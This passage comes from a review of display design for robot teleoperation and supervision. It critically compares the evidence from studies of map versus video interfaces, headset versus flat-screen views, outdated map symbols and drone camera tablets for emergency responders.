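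The map-centred interface filled the screen with a three-dimensional map made of blue blocks. A red model of the robot was in the middle, and a video panel moved around the model as the camera turned. The video-centred interface had a large video window, a smaller rear view like a car mirror, and distance warnings underneath. Its map was at the edge of the screen, and the operator could switch it off.

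### Sorting remarks into five kinds of awareness

The experts thought aloud while they drove. The researchers transcribed what they said and rated every remark under five headings, whose initials spell LASSO. A remark was positive if it showed correct understanding, negative if it showed a mistake or confusion, and neutral if the heading did not apply. Drury and colleagues published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

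| Heading | What the operator has to understand | Map-centred (100 remarks) | Video-centred (92 remarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the robot is in relation to landmarks | 15 positive, 18 negative | 13 positive, 13 negative |
| Activities | How the robot is moving and whether it is making progress | 6 positive, 3 negative | 14 positive, 1 negative |
| Surroundings | Which obstacles are close | 12 positive, 21 negative | 27 positive, 22 negative |
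| Status | The robot's condition, its mode and what that mode allows | 2 positive, 6 negative | 1 positive, 9 negative |
| Overall mission | How the whole search is going | 0 positive, 3 negative | 0 positive, 3 negative |

One remark could count under several headings. For example, an operator who said that the robot wasn't touching anything but wouldn't move might be right about its surroundings but wrong about its status, because safe mode was holding it back. To check the method, two researchers separately rated the same two runs. Their agreement score was 0.79 out of 1, or 0.68 after allowing for chance.

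Drury and colleagues conclude that the map was better for location and status, and the video for surroundings and activities. The evidence for the map is weak. People using it made slightly more correct remarks about location, but also more mistaken ones. The status result is based on a handful of remarks. The researchers also point out that operators learn the robot's status from mode and battery indicators, which are separate from the map and video.

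Only the difference in activities was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and even that needs some caution because the researchers, like Burke, made several comparisons. The gap in correct remarks about surroundings is large, but with eight people it could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

Only the video-centred robot had lights and a rear camera, and the blue blocks often covered the map-centred robot's video. Some of the advantage came from better video, then, rather than from its size on the screen. People looking at a large video image may also simply have more to say about obstacles.

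### What a symbol leaves out and what a camera leaves out

The results still fit what each display can show. A map symbol shows where something is and often which way it faces, but not what it looks like, so a steel door and a curtain can appear as the same line. Video shows appearance but doesn't record distance. A half-metre box two metres from the camera fills as much of the picture's height as a two-metre wall eight metres away. To place either on a map, the viewer needs to know its distance, where the camera was and where it was pointing.

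Movement is easier to see on video because the walls and floor slide past when the robot moves. On a map that shows 50 metres across 500 pixels, a robot has to travel ten centimetres to move its symbol by one pixel, so a robot stuck with its wheels spinning looks much like one creeping forward. But video loses this advantage when the camera follows a moving target, which helped mislead the colonel at Bagram.

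Both the map and the video help a supervisor know where the machine is. The map gives a position, but the experts often worked out where they were by recognising something on the video that they had passed earlier. Drury and colleagues think this explains why people using the map-centred interface, which had worse video, made more mistakes about location.

### One event on two displays

Suppose a robot searching a warehouse stops. The operator's video shows pallets on both sides and a gap ahead that looks wide enough. The commander's schematic shows the robot beside the loading bay, ten metres from a search team. If the operator says "It's stuck by the pallets", the commander can't find them because the map doesn't show them, and the operator may not know that the robot has reached the loading bay when the commander asks about it.

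The operator and the commander should each report what the other can't see on their display. The operator could report, "Stopped, pallets either side, gap ahead looks clear", and the commander could answer, "You're at the loading bay, Team 2 is ten metres north." The commander then knows what the robot is facing, and the operator knows that people are close by.

Neither of them knows why the robot stopped. A pallet may have caught a track, or safe mode may have stopped the robot because the gap was too narrow. If the commander assumes the robot is trapped and sends someone to free it, the operator could change modes and drive the robot away just as that person arrives. Both displays therefore need to show the mode and whether a person or the software is holding the robot still.

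Applying this to commanders is an inference, because all eight experts were driving. A commander probably depends on the map more than the experts did, because the commander didn't steer the robot to its current position.

### Putting the video inside the map

*Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks, 2007) describes a display designed to give operators the map and the video in a single picture. The robot's laser measures the distance to obstacles, and software turns the measurements into a map with the obstacles raised as solid blocks. The operator sees this virtual scene from above and behind a model of the robot. The live video appears in the scene in the direction the camera is pointing, so if the camera turns left, the video moves to the robot's left.

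The researchers compared this display with the usual arrangement of video and map (or distance readings) in separate windows. People drove the robot in all six experiments, although in some of them software prevented collisions. These are results from five of the tasks:

| Task | People | Combined display | Separate windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set route, simulated | 32 | 212 seconds, 30 collisions in total | 249 seconds, 237 collisions in total |
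| Follow a set route, real robot | 8 | 270 seconds, 6 collisions in total | 553 seconds, 83 collisions in total |
| Explore a room, simulated | 30 per display | 178 seconds, 5.1 collisions each | 272 seconds, 14.9 collisions each |
| Check side corridors with a movable camera, simulated | 44 per display | 157 seconds, 0.6 collisions each | 250 seconds, 6.0 collisions each |
| Search a cave for six minutes, simulated | 18 | 21.1 places identified | 18.1 places identified |

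The room experiment probably understates the combined display's advantage, because its times cover only the people who finished. Nine of the 30 people with the combined display got stuck and never finished, compared with 17 of the 30 with separate windows, so the times for separate windows leave out more of the weaker drivers.

Another experiment tested whether people need both map and video. In a simulated maze, 24 people using separate windows were fastest with the map alone, and adding video slowed them down. In a real building, 21 people were slowest with the map alone, and adding a map to the video did not make them faster. With a display that combined map and video, adding video did not hurt performance in the simulation, and people in the building did better with both than with either alone. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separate windows compete for attention, but they say this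 needs more study.

Separate windows also require people to combine several points of view. The video shows the view from the camera, one gauge shows the camera's tilt from the side, another shows its turn from above, and the map has north at the top. The combined display lets the viewer see at once that the camera is pointing sideways. *Improving Human-Robot Interaction through Interface Evolution* (Keyes, Micire and colleagues, 2010) describes an operator who turned the camera to identify a victim, let the robot drive itself out of a tight space, then forgot that the camera was off-centre and crashed into things. A supervisor with only a mirrored view might never have known that the camera had turned.

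The map-centred interface in Drury, Keyes and Yanco's comparison came from the same line of work as this combined display. It did well against separate windows in its designers' experiments, but less well against a video-centred interface that Keyes and Yanco had helped design. Each team tested its own interface, and design details, such as whether blocks cover the video, probably matter as much as the general idea.

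Most of the gains were in driving, which a commander does not do. When the 18 people in the cave experiment also searched a real building, the combined display did not significantly change how long they took or how many objects they found, although they identified each object about 10% faster. Nielsen and colleagues left the needs of a search director to future work. They expected a director to want to know what the team had explored and found and how it was using its resources, and warned that both too much and too little information would be harmful.

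One recommendation is to let people change the viewpoint, because a close view suits driving and a higher one suits planning. A commander would probably start from the high view, which shows every team, and zoom in to one robot's video when something happens. The map should probably also keep a fixed orientation. In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024), test subjects who drove a vehicle remotely criticised a map that rotated with it and asked for a fixed one they could pan and zoom. They found the map particularly useful when the video was poor.

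### Watching a drone without controlling it

*Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches* (Drury, Richer and colleagues, 2006) describes an older experiment that comes closer to a supervisor's position. Twelve employees of a technology company watched films of a simulated drone looking for lost hunters. The drone flew itself along a preset route, and the viewers controlled neither the aircraft nor the camera. When the viewers saw a hunter's orange jacket, they marked the position on a paper map for a rescue team.

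Each person watched one film with video alone and another with video of the same size set inside a three-dimensional picture of the terrain, with the drone's outline in front. When they marked the hunters' positions on a map, they were off by an average of 66 millimetres with video alone and 54 millimetres with the terrain, a statistically significant difference. These averages depend partly on the researchers' decision to count each unmarked hunter as a 125-millimetre error, half the width of the map. The terrain helped people work out where a hunter was but did not noticeably help them spot one, since they missed about three hunters with either display.

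The remaining error of 54 millimetres would have put the rescuers more than two kilometres from the hunter if the map had covered an area ten kilometres wide. When asked whether they always knew where the drone was in relation to the hunters, viewers gave the terrain display an average of 3.9 out of 7 and the plain video 2.7. A commander who needs an exact position should get coordinates from the system instead of estimating them from the picture, even if it has terrain around it. Like the commanders in the Nottingham experiment, these viewers had no other duties.

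### An outside view of a robot that plans for itself

When the robot chooses its own movements, the supervisor also has to work out why it can't do what it was told. *Cosmic Troubleshooting* (Filthaut, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot on the ground that astronauts have operated from the International Space Station. The astronaut gives it a goal, such as grasping an object, and the robot plans the steps. If it can't find a plan, it stays still and reports a failure. The cause may be that an arm is too far from the object, something is blocking the path, the head and body face different ways, or the robot is wrong about where things are.

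The existing display showed the view from the robot's head. A new version added an outside view, as in many video games. Sixteen employees of the German Aerospace Center, which developed the robot's software, tested the displays. Eight used each display to have a simulated robot fetch a power cell on Mars, install it and return to base. Average workload on the NASA-TLX was 24.5 with the outside view and 41.0 without it. Seven of the 16 belonged to the development team, so their ratings may differ from those of astronauts who didn't help build the system.

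Another 42 people took part online, 21 with each view. They looked at screenshots of 12 failures, tried to identify the cause of each and chose what to do next. Those with the outside view identified 83% of the causes, compared with 55% for those with the view from the robot's head. The outside view helped most when something blocked the robot or its head and body were out of line, problems that are hard to see from inside its head.

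The evidence that people also corrected the errors better is weaker. They chose harmful or time-wasting actions 11% of the time with the outside view and 22% without it, but this difference did not meet the stricter standard the researchers set because they were testing four outcomes. Filthaut and colleagues still conclude that the view helped people correct errors. It may well have, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

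These participants supervised the robot directly and could give it new commands themselves. A commander who has to go through an operator would probably benefit differently, by understanding why the operator needs time and by not ordering the robot to try the same thing again.

### When the map is wrong or out of date

A robot mapping an unknown building has to estimate its position from a map it is still drawing, so an error in one spreads to the other. Keyes and colleagues saw a robot slip, and everything it added to the map afterward was offset from reality, which disoriented the operator. Faulty sensors and moving objects can also spoil a map. If a robot's heading is wrong by five degrees, its symbol on the map will be about 1.7 metres off after 20 metres of straight driving, which is enough to put it on the wrong side of a wall. Nielsen and colleagues' simulated robots had perfect position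 data, so those experiments did not test this problem.

An operator with both map and video has a chance of noticing when the map is wrong. In Drury, Keyes and Yanco's experiment, some people saw the robot drive "through" blue blocks and stopped trusting the blocks. A commander with only a schematic map has nothing to compare a misplaced symbol with. A virtual outside view has the same problem, because the software draws it from the robot's own model of its surroundings. If that model places a power cell half a metre from its true position, the outside view will show it there too. Filthaut and colleagues point out that overlaying the model on the camera picture makes such errors obvious.

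A correct map can also become out of date. Obstacles stay on it after the robot leaves the room, which helps people remember the layout, but the map may still show a door as closed after someone has opened it. Video shows what is in front of the camera now, but not the rooms the robot has left. Because people move more than doors, their positions on a map go out of date sooner. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second could be anywhere within 42 metres of a symbol that is 30 seconds old, and the area to search quadruples every time the symbol's age doubles. A display could show the age beside each symbol or draw a circle that grows until someone sees the person again.

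A lost connection causes a similar problem. In *Mine Tunnel Exploration using Multiple Quadrupedal Robots* (2019), robots explored tunnels on their own, and the map at the base station ended where one of them had gone out of radio range. A commander could mistake the end of the map for the end of the tunnel unless the display marks where the signal was lost.

The same system let the operator catch wrong symbols on the map. When a robot's software recognised an object, the interface marked it on the map and saved the camera image with a box around the object. The software sometimes labelled a backpack as a fire extinguisher, and the operator easily rejected these errors by looking at the image. A commander could check symbols the same way, without constantly watching the live video.

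Newer systems try to show what the site looks like in the map itself. *Real-time Photorealistic Mapping for Situational Awareness in Robot Teleoperation* (2025) describes software that builds a lifelike three-dimensional map while the robot explores, so the operator can view the site from any angle. The paper's main tests of such a map are accuracy and speed. Realism could make an old map more misleading, because a sharp picture of an empty room looks like live video even if the robot left the room ten minutes ago.

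## Headsets: when the operator is immersed and the others are not

On a flat screen, an operator turns a three-dimensional map with a mouse. In a headset, the operator can walk around the map and see the robot's live video in the same space. Everyone else usually sees a flat copy of the headset's view, and that copy leaves out more than a copy of an ordinary screen would.

### A control room inside a headset

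Early headset interfaces for robots sent video from two cameras straight to the operator's eyes. The video filled the operator's view and left no room for a map. It also made many operators sick, because the cameras lagged behind their head movements. *The Cyber-Physical Control Room* (Walker, Gramopadhye and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that avoids both problems by putting the operator in a virtual room with the robot's data displayed around them.

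The operator drove the robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, by hand with the headset's two controllers. A stereo camera on the front of the robot filmed through two lenses, and the headset showed each eye only the picture from the lens on its side, so the operator saw the video in depth. The video appeared on a panel that slid around the edge of the virtual room to stay in front of the operator.

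A laser scanner on top of the robot measured the distance to surfaces all around it ten times a second. The software drew the measurements as a point cloud, a dense set of dots that shows the shapes of walls, furniture and people. The cloud stood in the middle of the virtual room, and a model of the robot inside it copied the real robot's position and posture. The operator could walk around the cloud, enlarge it to search for something, or shrink it to a miniature and view it from above.

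The operator therefore had a first-person view and an outside view at once, as in the flat combined display that Nielsen and colleagues tested, but here the outside view was live and showed people moving, including those behind the robot. The operator's viewpoint depended only on their own head and body, so a delay in the video affected one panel instead of the whole scene.

### Searching a warehouse with a partner on site

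Walker and colleagues tested the display with 24 people in an abandoned, cluttered warehouse. Twelve used the headset. The other twelve saw the same point cloud and the same video, without depth, in two windows on a flat screen, and drove with a keyboard and turned the cloud with a mouse.

In the scenario, a hurricane had damaged a chemical store, and the operator had to find six objects, such as a fire extinguisher and a box of fuses. An actor played a fieldworker inspecting the building. After finding each object, the operator had to find the fieldworker and discuss what to look for next. Meanwhile, the fieldworker had moved somewhere the robot's front camera would miss, such as a side closet. The point cloud still showed the fieldworker, so an operator who watched it while driving by video could see where the fieldworker had gone.

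| Outcome | Headset | Flat screen | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for the whole task | 30.4 minutes | 42.4 minutes | 0.046 |
| Conversations in which the operator pointed the robot's camera at the fieldworker's face | 71 of 84 | 26 of 84 | below 0.001 |
| Operator's confidence, out of 7 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 0.034 |
| Operator's view of the fieldworker as a decision maker, out of 7 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 0.039 |
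| Usability, out of 100 | 79.8 | 77.3 | 0.67 |

The headset group finished in 28% less time, but the groups were small and the difference only just reached statistical significance. The two displays also differed in several ways at once, including depth, hand controls and how people changed their viewpoint, so the trial can't show which of these saved the time.

Several of the separate searches for the fieldworker and for objects were significantly faster with the headset, and Walker and colleagues conclude that it helped operators keep track of the fieldworker. This is plausible, but an operator who drove faster would also find the fieldworker sooner, even without knowing where the fieldworker had gone. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by stopping the task and asking operators to point to the fieldworker.

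The difference in eye contact is more striking, because the robot's camera normally sat at knee height and operators had to hold down a control to look up. Headset users looked up more often as the task went on, while flat-screen users did so less. The statistical test treated all 168 conversations as independent, although each person took part in seven, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The evidence on decision making is weaker still, because it comes from one statement in a 32-item questionnaire, and testing every item would produce one or two such differences by chance.

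The fieldworker was an actor who also secretly supervised the robot. Operators thought the actor's tablet was a scanner, but it contained the robot's emergency stop and a control override, though the actor didn't need either. Someone beside the robot can see that it is about to hit a shelf without seeing the operator's display. The trial did not test a supervisor elsewhere who had only a copy of the headset view.

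### What the flat copy leaves out

A flat copy shows both of the viewer's eyes the same picture, so it loses stereo depth. Martins, Oakley and Ventura (2014) explain in *Design and evaluation of a head-mounted display for immersive 3D teleoperation* that an object appears in slightly different places in the pictures from two side-by-side cameras. The difference is proportional to the distance between the cameras divided by the distance to the object.

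With cameras 12 centimetres apart, the directions from the two cameras to an object differ by about 6.8 degrees at one metre and 3.4 degrees at two. Moving the object from ten metres to eleven changes the difference by only 0.06 degrees. The supervisor therefore loses the most depth information when the robot is reaching for something or squeezing through a gap, and very little when it is looking down a long corridor. For close work, a distance reading on the supervisor's screen could replace some of the missing depth.

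A flat copy is also hard to follow because it moves with the wearer's head. For *TransceiVR* (2020), Thoravi Kumaravel, Nguyen and colleagues interviewed five people whose work involved watching others use headsets. All five relied on a mirrored view and found it uncomfortable to follow. When they wanted to discuss an object, the wearer had often already looked away from it. If they spoke, the wearer might turn towards the voice, which moved the picture again. Directions such as "turn to your three o'clock" took effort because the watcher had to keep working out which way the wearer was facing.

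This problem would probably be worse in Walker and colleagues' control room. If the copied picture swings to the left, the robot may have turned, or the operator may have turned their head or walked around the point cloud. A commander could easily mistake the operator's glance for a manoeuvre by the robot. The copied picture would need one arrow for the robot's heading and another for the operator's gaze.

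The watcher also can't look anywhere the wearer isn't looking. Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues built a tablet display that partly solves this by letting the watcher freeze the picture, go back through the last two minutes, or open the most recent image from another direction. A scale shows which way the wearer is facing. If the watcher draws on the picture, the drawing appears in the headset at the right depth. If the drawing is outside the wearer's view, an arrow guides the wearer to it.

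Ten pairs compared the tablet with a plain mirrored view. The wearer assembled a virtual robot from parts, and the watcher, in the same room, had the instructions. All ten pairs finished correctly within 12 minutes with the tablet, but only four did with the mirrored view. Average times were 517 seconds with the tablet and 678 seconds with the mirrored view. The true gap was probably larger, because the researchers counted each unfinished attempt as 720 seconds. The pairs also made fewer mistakes and reported lower workload with the tablet.

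The task involved no automation and no robot in a real building, and the watcher already knew what the result should look like. The test compared the whole set of tools with the plain copy, so it can't show how much each tool helped. At a real site, stored pictures, like map symbols, would also need to show how old they are.

An outside camera is not always better. Emmerich, Krekhov and colleagues (2021), in *Streaming VR Games to the Broad Audience*, showed 217 people videos of someone playing one of three headset games. Each person watched both the player's view and footage from a fixed camera that showed the player from behind, inside the game world. Overall, 134 preferred the player's view, 60 preferred the outside view and 23 had no preference.

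The results depended on how much the player moved. In a shooting game that covered a whole island, viewers felt they missed more with the outside camera (3.9 out of 6) than with the player's view (2.7). They also thought they understood the game less well with the outside camera. In a game where the player stood still and blocks approached from the front, neither rating differed significantly between the two views. Six viewers said they preferred the outside view because the player's view gave them some form of motion sickness.

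These were opinions about three-minute entertainment videos, and viewers may have missed things without realizing it. Still, a fixed camera can show someone working at a bench, but a robot moving through a building soon leaves its view. An outside view made from the point cloud avoids this problem because it moves with the robot.

A supervisor may not need a copy of the headset. The flat display that Walker and colleagues used for comparison showed the same video as the headset, along with a point cloud that people could rotate. A commander with that display could look behind the robot while the operator looked ahead. The two would often see the scene from different angles, which makes words like "left" unreliable, as in the block puzzles with rotated views. Marking where the operator is looking on the commander's point cloud would help.

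### What the wearer stops seeing

A headset also cuts the operator off from the people nearby. The operator can't see a colleague's raised hand or the map on the command post wall. If a commander points at a screen and says "there", the operator can't see where. One feature of Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues' system addresses this by showing the wearer live video of the person outside the headset.

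Robotic surgery has a similar arrangement. A surgeon sits at a console with a magnified three-dimensional view and controls the robot's instruments directly, while an assistant stands beside the patient. According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, surgeons tend to become immersed in the console and block out the rest of the operating theatre. They can't clearly see the patient, the table, the team or the outside of the robot. The robot's arms commonly collide with each other, the assistant's arm or the patient.

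Colleagues can make up for what the surgeon misses if they speak up and the surgeon trusts them. Surgeons who have worked as bedside assistants better understand the assistant's difficulties. But when the surgeon controls more of the instruments, the bedside team has less to do and can lose interest. An officer whose only job is to watch a capable operator could lose interest too, even as the operator comes to depend more on someone else to notice what is happening nearby.

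### Whether people who watch need depth

In robotic surgery, the assistant usually follows the operation on a flat monitor. *Is high-quality robotic surgery a solo performance by the console surgeon?* describes how assistants have to judge depth from how tissues overlap and deform and how the instruments move. They also have to predict the surgeon's next movement to keep their own instruments out of the way. The article cites earlier studies in which giving the assistant a three-dimensional view shortened complex tasks.

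Students who only watched the surgeon did not benefit in the same way. In *A randomised trial of observational learning from 2D and 3D models* (Harris, Vine and colleagues, 2018), 90 medical students used a surgical robot to carry a ring along a curved wire without touching the wire. One group then wore special glasses to watch a 3D video of an expert doing the task on a monitor. Another group watched the same video in 2D, and the rest did a word puzzle.

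When the students tried the task again, both groups that had watched the expert made fewer errors for the time they took than the puzzle group. The two viewing groups did not differ significantly, either then or a week later. The researchers calculated that the first of these results was about 3.6 times as likely if depth made no difference as if it did. But every student had already tried the task at the three-dimensional console, so those who watched the flat video may have remembered the depth. The trial also measured learning, not whether a viewer could tell that an instrument was about to touch the wire.

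The two findings are compatible, because the assistant works in the same space as the surgeon's instruments and has to judge distances, while the students mainly needed to learn the aim and the sequence of steps. A commander deciding whether a robot should enter a room is more like the students, but one who has to stop a robot arm before it touches a suspicious package needs to judge distance, as the assistant does.

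Two people can also work well together with different views. *Remote Expert Evaluation of Tabletop Avatar Gaze Control* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that paired a "director", who saw a virtual scene from outside, with an "actor" immersed in it. These pairs did better than people working alone and about as well as pairs in which both people were immersed. This supports giving a supervisor a good outside view, although the director in that experiment had a purpose-built display instead of a flat copy.

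In these experiments, a headset wearer and a person watching the flat copy never answered the same questions about the same moment. *TeamPortal* (2025) notes that few studies of collaboration in virtual reality examine the effect of showing people one another's views. *Exploring Avatar-Based Representations of Desktop Analytical Workflows for Asymmetric Collaborative Visual Analytics* (2026) still treats it as an open problem to show someone what a colleague using a different kind of display is doing and paying attention to.

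Questions for such a test already exist in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a mock search-and-rescue task in which people share a room with a robot and get information about it through either augmented reality or a phone. At three points, the researchers test participants' awareness of matters such as a possible collision, the robot's next target and a person walking past. Putting the same questions to an immersed operator and a supervisor watching a flat copy of the view would show what each had missed.

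### Giving the supervisor a headset

Another option is to immerse the supervisor too. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, tested this for people who would help self-driving cars that had stopped because they could not decide what to do. This is supervisory control, since the person would only choose a direction and the car would carry out the manoeuvre.

Fifty-two licensed drivers watched 60 silent 360-degree videos filmed from the roof of a parked car. The scenes included roadworks, closed gates and dead ends. For each video, the driver pressed a button to send the car forward, left, right or back. Everyone watched half the videos in a headset, looking around by moving their heads, and half on a monitor, dragging the picture with a mouse. Because of equipment faults, only 47 people's decisions were usable.

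Decisions took an average of 4.65 seconds in the headset and 5.81 seconds on the screen. Accuracy was about 96% in the headset and 92% on the screen. Mutzenich's abstract describes people as more than twice as likely to answer correctly in the headset, but the odds of a correct answer doubled, not the probability. The headset prevented about four mistakes in every hundred decisions, which probably matters more than saving 1.2 seconds when a car is already standing still.

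Eye tracking, which gave usable data from 43 people, showed that they searched the scenes differently:

| Direction | Share of viewing time, headset | Share of viewing time, screen |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 84% | 67% |
| Left | 6% | 17% |
| Right | 8% | 11% |
| Behind | 2% | 5% |

Mutzenich suggests that people wearing the headset could check the sides with a small turn of the head, while dragging the picture on the screen led to wider and less precise searching. Some participants were also clumsy with the mouse, which may have made the screen results worse than they would be for trained staff.

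Looking ahead for longer helped people choose a direction, but this doesn't show that they knew more about the whole scene. Several complained that turning around was awkward in a heavy headset and a fixed chair. Mutzenich writes in the discussion that decisions to reverse took longer in the headset, which would fit these complaints, but the reported results do not show this delay. The headset would need a separate test for supervisors who must also notice someone approaching from behind.

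The screen in this experiment was much better than a mirrored view, because the viewer could look in any direction. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about how well people would do with a copy that someone else controlled. The experiment also doesn't settle how headsets compare with screens, since Mutzenich cites a 2020 experiment in which Georg and colleagues found no significant difference in awareness between the two.

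### Why findings on workload conflict

Mutzenich's participants reported no significant difference in workload between the headset and the screen. They felt more present in the scene with the headset but less comfortable, although eye strain, headache, fatigue and dizziness did not differ significantly. Results from other studies conflict on whether headsets make remote work easier, partly because changing the display often changes the depth and the controls too.

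Mamaladze (2024), in *Teleoperation in Assembly*, tested the effect of depth separately from that of the display device. People used a remotely controlled robot arm to put shapes into a box while watching directly, through a headset with depth, through the same headset without depth, or on a flat screen. They performed better and reported less workload with depth. The choice between headset and screen made only a marginal difference.

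Seeing in depth also has drawbacks. In *3D monitors improve performance on the HUGO™ RAS system*, 31 medical students practised on a surgical simulator with three-dimensional vision switched on or off. Those with it on worked faster, but they found it harder to focus their eyes and did not make significantly fewer errors such as dropping objects.

How the headset controls the robot also affects the result. In 2014, Martins and colleagues had people operate a tracked rescue robot through a stereo headset. Seeing in depth helped them perceive the scene and shortened a mock search. But the task took longer when turning the head also turned the robot, possibly because the robot could not keep up with the operator's head. Headsets have improved since then, from a field of view of 32 degrees in that study to about 90 in the one Mutzenich used.

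Using the head to aim only the camera works better. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026), people reported the lowest workload, 3.8, when they drove a robot with a joystick and aimed its camera with their heads. They reported 4.3 when they used a joystick for both, and 4.6, the highest, when they walked on a treadmill to move the robot and aimed the camera with a joystick. Testing only one of these arrangements could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about headsets in general.

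A headset's value also depends on the task. *MR-GLi* (2026) compares a headset with a monitor for controlling an underwater robot arm. The headset shows the readings beside the gripper, so the operator doesn't have to look away to see them, but it adds weight to the head and narrows the field of view. A commander gains less from this, because looking away to a map or a colleague is part of the job.

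Most of these tests were also short. At their average speed, Mutzenich's participants needed only about five minutes for the 30 headset videos, yet many complained of discomfort. Mutzenich recommends headsets for brief supervisory decisions, such as advising a stopped vehicle, rather than for long periods of remote driving.

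## A tablet for the commander: watching the camera or sharing control of it

With a mirrored view, a supervisor who wants to look at something else has to ask the operator to move the camera. *Design and Field Evaluation of a Mission Specialist Interface* (Peschel, Duncan and Murphy, 2022) instead describes a tablet that lets an emergency responder aim a drone's camera while a pilot flies the drone. The researchers tested it in two field studies with 26 specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, none of whom had used small drones. *Mission Specialist Human-Robot Interaction in Micro Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Peschel, 2012) gives a fuller account of the same studies, so the results are at least 14 years old.

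### Three roles and three interfaces

Small-drone teams tend to have three roles. The pilot flies and navigates. The mission specialist works the camera and collects information, but has no authority over the flight. The flight director plans and coordinates the mission, and can end it. The pilot is therefore the operator, and the flight director is a commander. In both studies the responders acted as mission specialists. A flight director was there for safety, but the researchers did not study that role.

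Mission specialists at the time usually looked at the pilot's screen or a copy of it. That screen showed the battery voltage, the flight time and the distance from home, which the pilot needed and the specialist mostly did not. The researchers wanted a display fitted to the specialist's own job. Across the two studies they tested three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the responder saw | Who moved the camera |
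|---|---|---|
| Watch and ask (both studies) | The drone's video, on a laptop in the first study and a tablet in the second | The pilot, on spoken instructions |
| Camera only (first study) | The video on a tablet | The responder, who could ask the pilot only to turn the drone |
| Camera and ask (second study) | The video on a tablet, with a map of the drone's position and heading, a compass, and zoom and tilt indicators | The responder, the pilot on request, or both |

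On the tablet, responders swiped to tilt the camera, pinched to zoom and pressed a button to take a picture.

Both studies took place at Disaster City, a training ground in Texas, around a staged train derailment with hazardous materials. The drone had little autonomy. A pilot flew it to three fixed points and held it at each one while an experimenter asked the responder questions, such as whether a tanker had punctures and how many. The responder then had to get a photograph of each puncture.

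### When responders preferred to ask

Each of the 16 responders in the first study made one flight with each arrangement. Afterwards, they rated their confidence and comfort at an average of 4.53 out of 5 when they watched and asked, and 3.56 when they controlled the camera themselves. They also took more pictures when they asked, an average of 6.63 per flight compared with 3.88.

The extra pictures aren't evidence that the responders found more. They could take pictures freely, and some had the pilot turn the drone in a full circle so they could photograph everything around the wreck. Peschel found that for clear-cut tasks, such as reading the number on a wagon, people did about equally well whether they shared control of the camera or asked the pilot to move it. For vaguer tasks, such as finding possible exposure hazards, they got more representative pictures by asking the pilot. Peschel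 suggests that giving an instruction takes little effort from the responder, although it makes more work for the pilot.

The test conditions also put the tablet at a disadvantage. The camera lagged behind the tablet's commands, partly because the drone was an older model, while the pilot's controls were faster and smoother. Nobody had hands-on practice beforehand. With both arrangements, every responder at some point lost track of how far the camera had zoomed or tilted. They tried to zoom in, or asked the pilot to, when the camera was already at its limit. In winds above ten miles an hour, the drone pitched back and forth, and they couldn't tell whether they had tilted the camera too far or the wind had moved it.

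A supervisor with a mirrored view can have the same trouble. If the picture stops zooming in, the camera may have reached its limit, the link may have frozen, or the pilot may not have heard the request. A zoom indicator lets the supervisor check whether the camera is at its limit without a radio call.

### When responders preferred the tablet

The researchers used a different drone for the second study and added the map and indicators. They gave each responder a training flight of up to five minutes and let tablet users ask the pilot for help at any time. They had planned for 16 people, but scheduling, weather and equipment problems left ten, all men. The percentages below are the share of responders who favoured the new tablet over watching and asking.

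| Task | Most confident with camera and ask | Most comfortable with camera and ask |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing images | 90% | 90% |
| Locating objects | 80% | 60% |
| Tilting the camera | 50% | 50% |
| Zooming the camera | 50% | 50% |

Sixty percent also thought that they and their team performed best with it. Two figures differ in Peschel's dissertation, which gives 90% for confidence in locating objects and 80% for comfort in capturing images. With ten people, each difference amounts to one person's answer.

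Only the result for capturing images is clearly different from chance. If ten people each tossed a coin, nine or more would get the same side about 2% of the time, but a split of six to four or wider would occur about 75% of the time. The questionnaire also offered three answers (doing it yourself, asking the pilot, or both), which the results reduce to two columns. The 90% figure therefore doesn't separate people who wanted the camera to themselves from those who mainly liked having a choice.

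Peschel and colleagues conclude that untrained responders prefer a display made for their role to the pilot's display. The second study didn't test that, because its tablet for watching and asking already left out the pilot's readouts. Only the laptop in the first study mirrored the pilot's display, and people preferred it to the tablet. No one tried the map and indicators without the camera controls. The map and indicators may account for much of the confidence, and a supervisor could have them without controlling the camera.

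The decisions a person makes should probably determine what their display leaves out. Battery voltage is clutter to someone counting punctures. A commander deciding whether to take another look at the tanker or send in a team needs to know that the drone has three minutes left, and "battery: three minutes" conveys that better than a voltage.

### Confidence without a measured gain

The researchers timed how long responders took to answer each question or get each picture. The published comparison uses geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very long times, while the dissertation gives both geometric means and ordinary averages. For two tasks that take one second and 100 seconds, the ordinary average is 50.5 seconds and the geometric mean is 10.

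| Task | Geometric mean, watch and ask | Geometric mean, camera and ask | p-value | Ordinary average, watch and ask | Ordinary average, camera and ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object identification | 5.8 s | 3.3 s | 0.096 | 15.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Evaluation, such as counting punctures | 6.7 s | 4.8 s | 0.197 | 13.4 s | 10.2 s |
| Image capture | 6.7 s | 5.6 s | 0.794 | 17.3 s | 21.9 s |

None of the differences was statistically significant. For image capture, the direction of the difference depends on which average is used, because more of the times with the tablet were very long. Peschel saw that people with the tablet carefully centred the object before pressing the button, which they did not do when the pilot took the picture.

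The study was too small to establish that the two methods take a similar amount of time, although Peschel and colleagues describe them that way. The 95% confidence interval for object identification, calculated from the published test, runs from the tablet being about 10% slower to being more than three times as fast. This range is probably too narrow, because the test treated 108 answers from ten people as independent.

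Some answers are also missing. Each arrangement had 180 timed tasks, but the analysis includes only 157 for watching and asking and 144 for the tablet. The reason is unclear. If people ran out of time on the missing tasks, leaving them out made the tablet look faster than it was.

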